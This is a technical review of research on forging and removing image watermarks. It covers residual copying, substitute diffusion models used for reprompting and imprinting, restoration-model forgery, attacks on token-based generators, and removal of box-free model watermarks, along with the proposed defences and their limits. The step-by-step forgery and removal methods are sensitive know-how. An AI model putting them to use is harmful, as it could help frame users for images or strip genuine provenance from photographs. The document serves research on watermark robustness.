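Oddly, the attack removed HiDDeN's mark most completely, although Dong and colleagues found that HiDDeN's residual carries over poorly to other images. The two groups trained their own versions of HiDDeN under different conditions, which may explain much of the difference. The tests also differ, because a forged residual has to produce the right message in an unfamiliar picture, while a subtracted one only has to disturb the message already there, which even a poorly fitting residual may do.

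*ResGuard* also complicates the conclusion that architecture determines transferability. Wang and colleagues changed only the training, penalising residuals that look alike in different images and simulating the attack. All five watermarks then survived the attack with more than 99% of their bits intact. This suggests that training aimed directly at the problem can make a difference, even if common variations in training may make little. They tested removal but not forgery, so the retrained decoders might still accept a copied watermark.

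### Decoders that ignore the picture

Giving every image a different residual can defeat averaging, but it doesn't by itself stop an attacker who copies the residual from a single image. Copying fails only if the decoder's output also depends on the image the residual is added to.

The Video Seal and TrustMark encoders both adapt strongly to the picture, and averaging 100 pictures forged neither mark well. Copying from one picture reached a bit accuracy of 0.83 on Video Seal but 0.61 on TrustMark. Souček and colleagues found that Video Seal's decoder tends to ignore the picture, and they suggest that TrustMark's decoder resists forgery because its output depends heavily on the picture. In a side experiment that supports this, they used the real encoders to mark a plain grey image, which gives the exact residual because the original is known, and added that residual to photographs. Bit accuracy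 was again 0.83 for Video Seal, and 0.54 for TrustMark, so better estimates of the residual would probably not have helped much against TrustMark.

The version of the transferability score that uses a single source picture tests the same thing without estimation or averaging, so if the decoder reads the residual in the source picture but not in another, the other picture must be the cause. CIN, VINE and MBRS each scored at least 0.94, while HiDDeN scored 0.37 and RivaGAN 0.08. Dong and colleagues also compared how much the decoders' final features changed with the picture and with the message. The picture had much less influence in the watermarks that are easy to copy.

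Ordinary training probably encourages decoders to ignore the picture. A decoder must recover messages from any picture, and the simplest way to do so is to learn a few fixed patterns and treat everything else as noise. Training doesn't penalise it for finding a message in a picture that the encoder never marked. In Dong's experiments, the networks with transferable marks learned to read messages after seeing relatively few pictures, which is consistent with this shortcut.

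Most verification systems do not check for copying either. According to *TetherMark*, the verifiers for TrustMark, VINE and Pixel Seal confirm that an image contains a message, but not that the message belongs to that image. TrustMark's resistance to copying is therefore a side effect of how its networks work. A provider can also tie the message to the image externally, as Dong's team does with CoverLock, which combines the message with a code computed from the image.

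Watermarks that depend on the image may be less reliable. In Dong's comparison, the decoders for the three easily copied watermarks read every bit correctly from unattacked images, while those for HiDDeN and RivaGAN read about 92% correctly. But five watermarks are too few to establish a general trade-off, and replacing RivaGAN's adaptive attention with a fixed pattern raised its bit accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.2%.

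## Attacking semantic watermarks with a substitute diffusion model

Copying a residual works only when the watermark is a small change to a finished picture. A semantic watermark is embedded in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so a forger needs a picture from which the provider's detector will recover that noise. A public diffusion model can often recover enough of the noise from a single marked picture to do this, although providers count on it being impossible without their own model, which they keep secret.

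### Running the model backwards

Generation starts from pure noise *z_T* and ends with a code *z*₀, which the model's autoencoder turns into a picture. At each step, a network *u* predicts the noise in the current code *z_t*, which gives an estimate of the finished code. The sampler then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,u(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,u(z_t,t)$$

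Here *α_t* shrinks as noise increases. This sampler, DDIM, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. To reverse the sampling, the detector encodes the picture and applies the same rule with *t* + 1 in place of *t* − 1.

The reversal is only approximate. An exact reversal would need the network's prediction for *z*_{t+1}, which the detector has not reached yet, so the detector uses the prediction for *z_t* and relies on neighbouring steps being similar. It also usually has to work without the user's prompt. Semantic watermarks have to tolerate the resulting errors. In its standard setting, Gaussian Shading copies each bit of a 256-bit message 64 times, giving one bit for each of 16,384 noise values. It encrypts these copies, and each encrypted bit sets the sign of one noise value. The detector reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority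 vote among the 64 copies of each message bit.

This tolerance also helps an attacker who has a different model from the generator. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the mean squared error between the original noise and the recovered noise. The noise has a variance of 1, so the error between two unrelated samples would be 2. For Gaussian Shading on SDXL, the error was 0.43 when the noise was recovered with SDXL itself and 1.24 when it was recovered with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

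Noise recovered with an error of 1.24 can still be accurate enough to forge a watermark. If the recovered noise also has a variance of 1, its correlation with the original is 0.38, and about 62% of the signs match. A majority vote among 64 such signs would be right about 98% of the time if the errors were independent. They evidently aren't, because forgeries that Müller and colleagues made with the same pair of models matched about 91% of the message bits, which was still more than the 71% that their detector required.

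### Reprompting and imprinting

Müller and colleagues designed two forgery attacks. In both, the attacker first encodes one watermarked image with a public model, then runs that model backwards to estimate the watermarked noise.

In reprompting, the attacker gives this marked noise back to the public model with a new prompt, and the model generates whatever image the attacker asked for. This takes 30 seconds to two minutes on one graphics processor. With Gaussian Shading, the attacker can make further versions by picking a new random size for each noise value and keeping its sign, since only the signs carry the message. Reprompting produces only synthetic pictures, so it suits an attacker who wants to blame a user for an offensive image.

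Imprinting alters an existing picture, which may be a genuine photograph. The attacker encodes the photograph as *z*₀ᶜ and searches for a change *δ* to the code that brings its recovered noise closer to the marked noise:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\,I_A(z_0^{c}+\delta)-\tilde z_T^{\,w}\big\|_2$$

*I_A* stands for running the attacker's model backwards, and the last term is the noise estimated from the marked picture. Each search step requires tracing its effect through the whole backward run, so 150 steps took 25 to 40 minutes.

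Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the substitute against four target models. They reprompted 1,000 watermarked images from each target and imprinted watermarks on 100 photographs. The table shows how many forgeries the real detector accepted.

| Target model | Watermark | Reprompting, one attempt | Imprinting, 50 steps | Imprinting, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on anime | Gaussian Shading | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
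| | Tree-Ring | 89.6% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | Gaussian Shading | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | Tree-Ring | 96.8% | 72% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | Gaussian Shading | 93.4% | 91% | 96% |
| | Tree-Ring | 87.5% | 55% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | Gaussian Shading | 65.6% | 66% | 95% |
| | Tree-Ring | 12.8% | 12% | 23% |

Gaussian Shading was generally easier to forge than Tree-Ring, even though its detector allowed only one false alarm in a million, compared with one in a hundred for Tree-Ring's. The Gaussian Shading detector also searched a pool of 100,000 users, and it attributed every forgery it accepted to the user whose watermark the attacker had copied.

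Several attempts per picture raised reprompting's success rate further, to 88% for Gaussian Shading and 35% for Tree-Ring on FLUX.1. A picture counted as a success if any of up to nine candidates passed, but an attacker without a detector couldn't tell which one had. Müller and colleagues call their attacks black-box, but a single reprompting attempt, or imprinting for a fixed number of steps, needs no queries and is therefore a no-box attack.

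Imprinting damages the picture noticeably. PSNR was about 22 decibels after 50 steps and 20 after 150, so a typical pixel value was off by 20 to 26 grey levels. LPIPS rose from about 0.16 to 0.25. Slight shifts in edges, which viewers may not notice, cause part of the low PSNR, but small faces and lettering changed visibly. Encoding and decoding a photograph is enough to distort them. An attacker can exclude these areas from the search and paste the original pixels back afterwards.

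The same search removes a watermark if the attacker starts from the marked picture and aims for the opposite of its noise. After 100 steps, the detector no longer found Gaussian Shading in any picture from the four targets. After 150 steps, it found Tree-Ring in at most 14% of pictures. By then, PSNR had fallen to between 19 and 22 decibels.

However, this removal attack can push bit accuracy well below the 50% expected by chance. After 150 steps, the bit accuracy for Gaussian Shading averaged 2% on the anime model, 19% on SDXL and 27% on PixArt-Σ. The detector in the test flagged only pictures with too many matching bits. A two-sided detector would also flag pictures with a bit accuracy below about 29%, and all three averages are below that. Stopping near 50% avoids this, but bit accuracy reached that level after about 20 steps on the anime model and 50 on SDXL, so an attacker without access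 to the detector would have to guess when to stop.

### What the two models have to share

The table lists the four targets from most to least similar to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The anime model shares Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder and most of its learned behaviour. SDXL has a similar kind of network but its own autoencoder. PixArt-Σ has an autoencoder close to SDXL's but uses a different type of network, a transformer. FLUX.1 is also a transformer, and its autoencoder's code has 16 channels per position instead of four. Forgery gets harder down the table, but too many things change at once to tell which of them matters.

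Müller and colleagues therefore tried reprompting between every pair of seven models. Two of these, Common Canvas and Stable Diffusion 2.1, help separate the effect of training data from that of model design. Common Canvas was trained from scratch to generate images, using a different collection than Stable Diffusion's, but it uses the same autoencoder weights as Stable Diffusion 2.1. Forgeries transferred well between the two, so the substitute's training images can come from a different distribution than the target generator's, at least when the models share an autoencoder.

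The other model, Mitsua Diffusion One, has its own training data and its own autoencoder, which turns the same picture into a clearly different code. Forgeries still transferred easily between Mitsua and Common Canvas. Across all the pairs, attacks tended to succeed when the autoencoders were similar, but this result shows that a shared autoencoder isn't necessary. The two models still had the same general design, with the same type of network and a four-channel code.

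It is less clear why independently trained models agree so well. Denoisers trained on separate halves of one photograph collection learn nearly the same function, and large models trained on different collections may do something similar. But nobody has tested that explanation on these attacks.

The low Tree-Ring rates on FLUX.1 are also weak evidence of poor transfer. Tree-Ring puts its pattern into one channel of the code, which has four channels in most of these models but sixteen in FLUX.1. The signal is therefore weaker in FLUX.1 from the start, and the removal attack erased it completely within 50 steps. Gaussian Shading benefits from the extra channels because it can store 256 copies of each bit instead of 64.

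Lee and colleagues extended the comparison to six watermarks and added Stable Diffusion 3, another transformer with a 16-channel code. RingID, HSTR and HSQR hide patterns in the frequencies of the noise, as Tree-Ring does, while TAG stores bits in the noise, as Gaussian Shading does. The table gives the share of forgeries accepted after 100 imprinting steps with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the substitute. The detectors allowed one false alarm in a thousand for the frequency patterns and one in a million for TAG and Gaussian Shading.

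| Target model | Tree-Ring | RingID | HSTR | HSQR | Gaussian Shading | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 83% | 100% | 55% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 73% | 85% | 14% | 42% | 97% | 99% |
| FLUX.1 | 14% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 88% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 94% | 89% |

The choice of watermark matters as much as the choice of substitute. The two watermarks that store bits were easy to forge on every target model, while three of the four frequency patterns could almost never be forged on the two models least similar to the substitute.

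Lee and colleagues explain the effect of a mismatched model with a lower bound on the error in the forged noise:

$$D_{\min}(R)\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{irr}}+\sigma^2\,2^{-2(R-I_{\mathrm{pen}})}$$

*R* is how much information about the noise the attacker extracts, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *I*_pen is a penalty for using the wrong model. The second term shrinks as the attacker extracts more information, but the first term, *D*_irr, does not shrink, so no amount of computing brings the error to zero. The proposed formula defines *D*_irr as a divergence between probability distributions, but the experiments estimate it as a difference between squared errors, so the measurements illustrate the idea without testing the bound.

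A minimum error doesn't prevent forgery either, because the detector accepts noise that is far from exact. Forging Stable Diffusion 2.1's marks with Stable Diffusion 3, rather than with 2.1, roughly doubled the error for Tree-Ring, from 0.62 to 1.29. Yet reprompting succeeded for 97% of Tree-Ring marks and 99% of Gaussian Shading marks. Lee and colleagues suggest that a 16-channel substitute captures finer detail. If so, an attacker does better with a model whose code is more detailed than the target's than with one whose code is less detailed.

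### Removing Tree-Ring with only the autoencoder

An attacker may need only a diffusion model's autoencoder. Companies often build new generators around a public autoencoder because training one is expensive, and many publish the autoencoder they used. *A Crack in the Bark* (Lin and Juarez, 2025) exploits this to improve the classifier attacks on Tree-Ring that had largely failed when the unmarked training pictures were photographs.

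Tree-Ring's pattern fades as the model removes noise, but a faint trace remains in the frequencies of the finished code. Lin and Juarez encoded 7,000 watermarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 7,000 ImageNet photographs, then trained a classifier to tell the codes apart by their frequencies. To attack a picture, they changed its code in 200 small steps until the classifier labelled it as not watermarked, then decoded the result.

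They repeated this with other autoencoders and with raw pixels. They also tried replacing the photographs with unmarked pictures from the target model, made from the same prompts and random seeds, which an outsider couldn't normally obtain. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures that the Tree-Ring detector still recognised at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without an attack, it recognised 96.8%.

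| What the classifier sees | Trained with unmarked pictures from the target | Trained with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from the target's own autoencoder | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Codes from SDXL's autoencoder | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Codes from a 16-channel autoencoder | 45.0% | 48.6% |
| Raw pixels | 52.9% | 48.5% |

Training the substitute model on photographs, which differ in distribution from the target generator's output, hardly weakened the attack when the right autoencoder was used. The wrong autoencoder weakened it a great deal, and the 16-channel one was little better than none. The watermark also survived in about 48% of attacked images from another generator, which works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder.

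It is unclear how closely SDXL's autoencoder is related to the target's. Lin and Juarez describe it as a fine-tuned version of the target's, but Müller and colleagues found that its codes resemble those of PixArt-Σ and that those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 form a separate group.

The raw-pixel result also shows that training on photographs doesn't always make a classifier learn the wrong difference. In *WAVES*, a classifier trained on marked pictures and ImageNet photographs left every Tree-Ring mark detectable, but the same approach left fewer than half detectable here. Lin and Juarez trained their classifier from scratch instead of fine-tuning one that already recognised objects, and they suspect the pretrained network relied on broader features of the pictures.

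The reported damage to the pictures is small, with an LPIPS change of 0.012 for the realistic version of the attack. That figure is the change in each picture's distance from a reference photograph, which can be small even when the attacked picture is quite different from the marked one. The example images are more reassuring, since they show no obvious artefacts except with SDXL's autoencoder.

Lin and Juarez recommend a private autoencoder as a short-term defence, although providers would lose the savings from using a ready-made one. It would probably be less effective against reprompting, which worked between Mitsua and Common Canvas despite their different autoencoders. Lin and Juarez's attack also needs thousands of watermarked pictures, so they suggest that providers change keys regularly and limit how many pictures a user can collect under each key.

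### Forging with ready-made restoration models

Imprinting is slow and leaves visible damage because it uses optimisation to add the mark to a picture. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids optimisation with an attack called Plug-and-Plant, which uses publicly available models for sharpening small pictures or repairing damaged faces.

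Such a model normally starts from random noise and turns it into a clean version of the input picture, guided by the input's visual features and sometimes by an automatic caption. Plug-and-Plant replaces the random noise with noise recovered from a marked picture:

1. The attacker runs a public model, here Stable Diffusion 2.1, backwards on one marked picture to estimate its noise.
2. The attacker gives this noise to the restoration model as its starting point.
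3. The restoration model rebuilds the attacker's chosen photograph from it.

The attack requires its first step only once per watermark and involves no training. Zhu and colleagues report that it is up to 50 times faster than earlier methods.

They tested the attack on two collections of real-world photographs and on celebrity faces. With Gaussian Shading on SDXL, the detector accepted at least 99% of the forgeries made with each of four super-resolution models (StableSR, SeeSR, CCSR and HoliSDiP), both versions of the restoration model DiffBIR, and CtrlRegen. The face-restoration version of DiffBIR matched 87% of the message bits on the celebrity faces. CtrlRegen matched the most, 92% to 94%, about as many as imprinting did.

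CtrlRegen removes watermarks by starting from fresh noise, so an attacker who supplies marked noise instead gets a forgery tool from the same design.

The margin above the detection threshold is smaller on PixArt-Σ. Forgeries made with CtrlRegen on one photograph collection matched 74% of the bits, compared with 77% for imprinting. Müller and colleagues' threshold for Gaussian Shading was about 71%, so many of these forgeries would still pass, but errors from compression or resizing could push some below it.

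Zhu and colleagues count better-looking output as an advantage of restoration models, which produce sharper pictures than imprinting does. But a forger trying to discredit a news photograph needs the result to match other copies of it, and invented detail could give the forgery away. Restoration also tends to erase any post-hoc watermark already in the photograph, which could remove evidence of its real origin.

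### Generators that build pictures from tokens

Autoregressive generators build a picture from tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of visual building blocks, instead of starting from noise. A watermark makes such a generator choose certain "green" tokens slightly more often. To detect the watermark, the provider encodes the picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. The provider then computes a *p*-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would contain at least that many green tokens.

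*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* tested substitutes for the provider's encoder at three levels of similarity: an unrelated encoder, the provider's encoder before fine-tuning for watermarking, and an exact copy of the fine-tuned encoder. The attack makes small pixel changes that push the picture's code away from its current value to remove a mark, or towards the code of a marked picture to forge one. The table gives the median *p*-value after the attack. The detector reports a watermark when the *p*-value is 0.01 or below.

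| Watermark | Attacker's aim | Unrelated encoder | Closely related encoder | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndexMark | Removal | 0.0002 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| WMAR | Removal | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ClusterMark | Removal | 0.0000004 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| IndexMark | Forgery | 0.10 | 0.10 | below 10⁻⁷⁶ |
| WMAR | Forgery | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ClusterMark | Forgery | 0.10 | 0.11 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A closer substitute improved removal at every stage. Forgery worked only with an exact copy of the encoder, and even that failed on WMAR. A closely related encoder was no better than an unrelated one. Removal only has to change tokens, while forgery has to change many of them to specific values at once. The paper suggests that forgery is easier when each token's code has few dimensions. The generator on which forgery worked best uses 8 dimensions, and the others use 256.

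A closer substitute can even be a disadvantage. A second removal attack, which swaps each token for a near neighbour in the substitute's list, worked best against ClusterMark with an unrelated encoder. ClusterMark treats groups of similar tokens as one, and an accurate encoder tends to pick a replacement from the same group, which leaves the count unchanged.

By contrast, BitMark, designed for a generator that produces bits instead of tokens, is hard to remove but easy to forge. Pixel changes optimised against unrelated encoders made the detector accept 59% of ordinary photographs as watermarked on average, and 88% with the best of those encoders. A closely related encoder raised this to 99%, all at a PSNR of around 32 decibels. These attackers could query the detector every ten steps and keep their best attempt, so the figures would be lower for a no-box attacker.

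Forging BitMark may not require a model. BitMark favours alternating bits, which leaves a regular pattern in the pixels. Adding a few peaks to a photograph's frequency spectrum imitates that pattern well enough to fool the detector 79% of the time at 35.4 decibels. The researchers needed detector queries to find suitable peaks, but could then reuse them on any photograph.

BitMark is meant to help developers keep AI-generated pictures out of future training data, so a photographer could forge the mark on their own work to have developers exclude it. Raising the detector's threshold would reject some of these forgeries. But it would also miss pictures from models that learned a weakened form of the mark from BitMark images in their training data, and detecting those pictures is one of BitMark's claimed advantages.

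### Telling forged noise from genuine noise

A stricter threshold doesn't protect diffusion watermarks from forgery either. Müller and colleagues compared their forgeries with genuine marked pictures after JPEG compression, added noise, slight rotation and similar changes. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject genuine pictures after ordinary editing. Some forgeries scored as well as unedited marked pictures.

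Lee and colleagues propose a separate check before the detector reads the watermark. It compares the noise recovered from a submitted picture with the exact noise the provider used to generate the original. A forger's model shifts the noise in a consistent way, so the two noise vectors point in noticeably different directions. When the forger's model differed from the target model, the check usually separated forged from genuine pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 or more. When the forger had the same model, the AUC for reprompted Tree-Ring pictures fell to 0.955, which leaves some overlap between forged and genuine pictures.

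The check has drawbacks that the AUC doesn't measure. A provider must be able to reproduce the starting noise of every picture it has generated, presumably by storing a random seed for each. For Gaussian Shading, the message and key are not enough to reproduce this noise, because they fix only its signs. Adding heavy noise to genuine pictures, or distorting them in some other ways, also spreads out their similarity scores, so a strict cut-off would wrongly reject some of them.

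Switching to the PRC watermark may be a better defense. Lee and colleagues found that this error-correcting watermark resists forgery much better than the others when the attacker's model differs from the provider's. It can still fail when the two models are identical, so a company that uses PRC with an unmodified public model gains little from it.

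## Copying the watermarking step of an image-processing service

Some online services remove rain or noise from a user's picture, or change its style, and return the result with a hidden watermark. The user chooses the input picture, and some inputs make the watermark easy to isolate in the output.

Owners add these marks to prove theft. A good processing model is expensive to train, but a competitor can send the service thousands of pictures, collect the results and train a new model to reproduce them. The owner hopes that this copy will learn to add the mark too. Researchers call this copying a surrogate attack, which is an older use of "surrogate" than the one in transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker's network stands in only for the watermark decoder, whereas here it is a copy of the whole service that the attacker wants to use or sell.

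### Why a copy learns the mark

*Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (2020) introduced the first watermark for such models, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, developed it further. The scheme has three networks:

1. The processing network does the work, for example turning a rainy photograph *a* into a dry one, *b*.
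2. The hiding network, which is the watermark encoder, adds the mark to *b* and produces *b′*.
3. The extraction network, which is the decoder, recovers the mark from a picture.

The mark is a picture, such as a logo, and the extraction network should return a blank picture when it finds no mark. The owner seals the first two networks together, so users see only *a* and *b′*. Later papers call these watermarks "box-free" because the owner can check a suspected copy using only its output pictures.

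Suppose the hiding network adds the same residual *w* to every picture. An attacker who trains a copy *C* on the service's inputs and outputs then minimises

$$\sum_i \big\|C(a_i)-(b_i+w)\big\|^2$$

The loss reaches zero only if the copy both processes the picture correctly and adds *w*. A copy that processes pictures perfectly but leaves out the mark still has an error of *w* on every picture.

Zhang and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee, but the training loss only weakly penalizes a copy that leaves out the mark. In their chest X-ray task, where the service removes the ribs, the mark changes a typical pixel value by about 1 grey level. In one of their tests, a copy's output was off by about 14 levels. Since the loss squares these errors, leaving out the mark would increase the loss by less than 1%.

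At first, the owner's extraction network could hardly ever read the mark in a copy's output, because it had been trained on cleanly marked pictures and copies reproduce the mark with noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one copy themselves and trained the extraction network further on that copy's outputs. The network could then read the mark in at least 93% of pictures from copies with various designs and loss functions, except in one configuration, where the rate was 71%. An ordinary HiDDeN watermark was unreadable in every copy's output, but its decoder apparently had no such extra training.

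The attacker's choice of pictures made little difference. In the rain-removal task, the watermark networks were trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC and the copies on photographs from MS-COCO. The copies' training pictures were therefore out-of-distribution for the watermark networks, although both collections contain everyday scenes. The copy's quality mattered more. In the X-ray task, the owner could read the mark in 3% of pictures from a very small copy and 99% of those from a larger copy of the same design.

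Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, build the mark into the processing model itself. They train the model until a fixed decoder reads the owner's 100 bits from every picture the model produces. At each training step, they also add random noise to the model's weights in several ways and require the mark to remain readable each time. The model's weights end up in a wide region where the mark survives, so fine-tuning a stolen model is less likely to remove it.

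They tested copying on a model that turns photographs into Monet-style paintings. Bit accuracy was 0.79 whether or not the copy had the same architecture as the original, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for two earlier schemes. It fell to about 0.72 when the copy was also trained to fool a discriminator. If a detector requires 70 matching bits and errors are independent, about 99% of individual pictures would pass at 0.79 and roughly three-quarters at 0.72. It isn't obvious why the method helps against copying, because a copy doesn't start from the owner's weights.

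### Overwriting the mark before copying

An attacker can also tamper with the service's outputs before training on them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a second hidden logo to the outputs. Their usual correlation test failed to find the original mark in any of the copied model's pictures, although a separate classifier still detected it in some cases. The copy's PSNR fell by less than 0.4 decibels. When they trained the extraction network on pictures overwritten with 90 other marks, it again extracted the original mark from at least 99% of the copy's pictures.

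Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *High-frequency Matters* that overwriting a watermark with a second one of the same kind defeated existing schemes almost every time. They found that the marks lie mainly in fine detail, where the second mark disturbs the first. Their defence trains the watermark networks against an overwriting network, so that the extraction network learns to recover the first mark after a second is added. As with other re-watermarking, the attacker's own mark stays readable, which leaves ownership open to dispute.

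### Training a remover on the extractor's answers

An owner who opens the extraction network to the public, so that anyone can check a picture, also gives attackers something to learn from. An, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks*, use its answers to train a removal network *R*. The loss is

$$\big\|R(b')-b'\big\|^2+\big\|E(R(b'))-w_0\big\|^2$$

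where *E* is the extraction network and *w*₀ is the blank picture it returns when it finds no mark. The first term keeps the picture close to the marked version, and the second pushes the extractor's answer towards blank.

To train *R*, the attacker needs the gradient of the second term, which shows how changing each pixel would change the extractor's error. With only query access, the attacker can estimate it by making many tiny random changes to the picture and recording how much each one changes the answer. If *ℓ*(*x*) is the second term for a picture *x*, *v_i* is a random direction and *h* is a small step, the estimate is proportional to

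$$\sum_i \frac{\ell(x+h\,v_i)-\ell(x)}{h}\,v_i$$

The team tested the attack on rain removal with Zhang and colleagues' scheme and another from 2020 whose extraction network also requires a secret key. The attack removed every mark, with a PSNR of 34.8 decibels on Zhang's scheme and 41.8 on the other. A modified version made the extraction network return a logo the attacker had chosen.

An and colleagues say that estimating a single gradient value can take hundreds of queries. They trained the remover for 100 passes over 6,000 pictures, so even 100 queries per picture on each pass would total 60 million, far beyond any daily limit on checks.

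The paper also describes a remover that never uses the owner's extractor. The attacker trains their own hiding and extraction networks, then trains a remover against them, much as transfer attacks use surrogate decoders. The team tried three designs for the hiding network and two for the extraction network. With one extraction design, all three removers erased every mark from both schemes. With the other, the removal rate ranged from 4% to 100%. The team did not succeed in writing a chosen logo this way in any of the tests.

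This is weak evidence that removers transfer to sturdier watermarks, because Zhang and colleagues' mark is fragile. In the same paper, even the mildest JPEG compression tested (quality 90) made it unreadable in every picture.

### What the gradient shield changes

An, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Decoder Gradient Shield*, defend against the gradient attack by altering the extractor's answers. Let *W* be the owner's mark and *Z* the picture that the extraction network produces. If the two match closely, with a correlation above 0.96, the service returns

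$$Z^{*}=W+P\,(W-Z)$$

instead of *Z*. *P* is a positive definite matrix, in practice a diagonal one with very small positive entries. The returned picture is therefore the true mark plus a shrunken, reversed copy of the extraction error. If the network finds no mark, the service returns its answer unchanged.

For example, a pixel might have a value of 100 in the mark and an entry of 0.1 in *P*. If the network produces 110 for that pixel, the service returns 99. If the attacker's remover then weakens the mark, the network's value might rise to 120, closer to the blank value of 255. The service would then return 98, which is further from blank. An attacker who trusts these outputs will conclude that the change was a mistake.

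The entries in the team's tests were far smaller, mostly between 0.00001 and 0.0001, or smaller. A service that returns pictures with whole-number pixel values would round such differences away. It would in effect return a stored copy of the mark, and the attacker's gradient estimates would be zero.

The proof shows that, for a squared-error loss, the altered gradient at the extractor's output points more than 90 degrees away from the true one. This doesn't rule out an attacker training a remover. The angle can also change as the gradient passes back through the extractor's layers to the picture. The angle stays the same if all entries of *P* are equal, but then the attacker can recover the true direction by flipping the sign.

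The experiments favoured the attacker by providing exact gradients, so it did not have to estimate them. The remover learned to erase the mark almost perfectly when the extractor was unshielded. With the shield, the training loss barely changed, and the owner could still read the mark in the attacked pictures for both rain removal and style transfer. Flipping the sign of the gradient weakened the defence, which then held only when the entries of *P* were about a millionth or smaller.

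*Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing new random entries for each query, which makes the change harder to reverse. It also adds two variants, one that slightly alters the picture before it enters the extraction network and one that alters the values inside one of the network's layers. Both use a random change at right angles to the gradient that the attacker wants, which distorts the gradient but, to a first approximation, leaves the extractor's error the same. The variants take 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.0001 seconds for the original. The original and both variants stopped the gradient attack in every main test.

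The shields protect only the extraction network, so they can't affect an attacker who never queries it. An and colleagues say explicitly that their defence doesn't cover such attacks, which include the remover trained on substitute networks and the team's next attack.

### Pictures that the service leaves alone

Suppose someone uploads a photograph taken in dry weather to a rain-removal service. The processing network has no rain to remove, so it leaves the photograph almost unchanged, and the hiding network then adds the mark. The user now has the photograph with and without the mark, and can subtract one from the other to get the residual.

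An, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, build two attacks on this idea. If *M* is the processing network, *H* the hiding network and *q* a query picture, then

$$M(q)\approx q\quad\Rightarrow\quad H(M(q))\approx H(q)=q+w_q$$

where *w_q* is the residual for that picture. Sealing the two networks together hides what passes between them, but it doesn't help when the attacker already knows what that is. For an image-editing service, the attacker can use a masked picture in which the model may change only a small patch.

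The attacker collects many such pairs and trains a network on them. One option is to learn the inverse of the hiding network, which takes a marked picture and returns a clean one. The other is to learn a forward copy, *S*, which adds the mark to a clean picture as the hiding network does. To clean a real output *b′*, the attacker applies the forward copy to the original input *a* and subtracts the residual it adds:

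$$\hat b=b'-\big(S(a)-a\big)$$

The attacker uses *a* because they cannot see *b*, the processed, unmarked picture. The method therefore works only if the hiding network adds nearly the same residual to the rainy photograph as to the dry one. The team measured a correlation between the two residuals of 0.64 to 0.80 for rain removal and around 0.9 for image editing. For rain removal, the residuals differed by about 5 grey levels, which accounts for nearly all of the error in the cleaned pictures.

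The extraction network could also read the logo from the residual alone. Decoding these marks hardly depends on the picture, as with watermarks that are easy to copy between images, so an additive estimate is enough to cancel them.

The team tested both attacks on rain removal and on image editing with Stable Diffusion, using the keyed scheme and a later version of Zhang and colleagues' scheme. The table gives the share of watermarks removed and the PSNR relative to the service's hidden, unmarked output.

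| Attack | Keyed scheme, rain removal | Keyed scheme, editing | Zhang's scheme, rain removal | Zhang's scheme, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 100%, 28.13 dB | 100%, 26.60 dB | 100%, 29.86 dB | 100%, 26.78 dB |
| VAE regeneration | 100%, 32.89 dB | 97%, 31.18 dB | 100%, 32.67 dB | 98%, 32.54 dB |
| Inverse of the hiding network | 100%, 33.38 dB | 100%, 31.75 dB | 100%, 33.98 dB | 100%, 31.41 dB |
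| Forward copy | 100%, 33.75 dB | 100%, 32.05 dB | 100%, 34.69 dB | 100%, 32.60 dB |

VAE regeneration comes close to matching the attacks by An and colleagues, who say that theirs substantially outperform existing ones. It removed at least 97% of the marks, with a PSNR at most about 2 decibels below the forward copy's, and it needs no specially chosen queries. Even JPEG compression removed every mark, though it reduced image quality more. The perfect removal rate therefore partly reflects how fragile these marks are.

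The test for removal was also lenient. It counted a mark as removed once the extracted logo's correlation with the original was 0.96 or lower, so a noisy but recognisable logo could count as removed. The extracted pictures shown as examples are more convincing, since they are almost blank apart from scattered dots on the keyed scheme.

### Where the query pictures came from

The query pictures were new to the service but came from the same source as its training pictures. For rain removal, the team split 12,000 PASCAL VOC photographs in half, using one half to train the service's watermark and the other for the attack. For image editing, they split 12,000 Stable Diffusion pictures in the same way. They tested no queries from another source, so the results don't show how well the attack works with pictures unlike those used to train the watermark networks.

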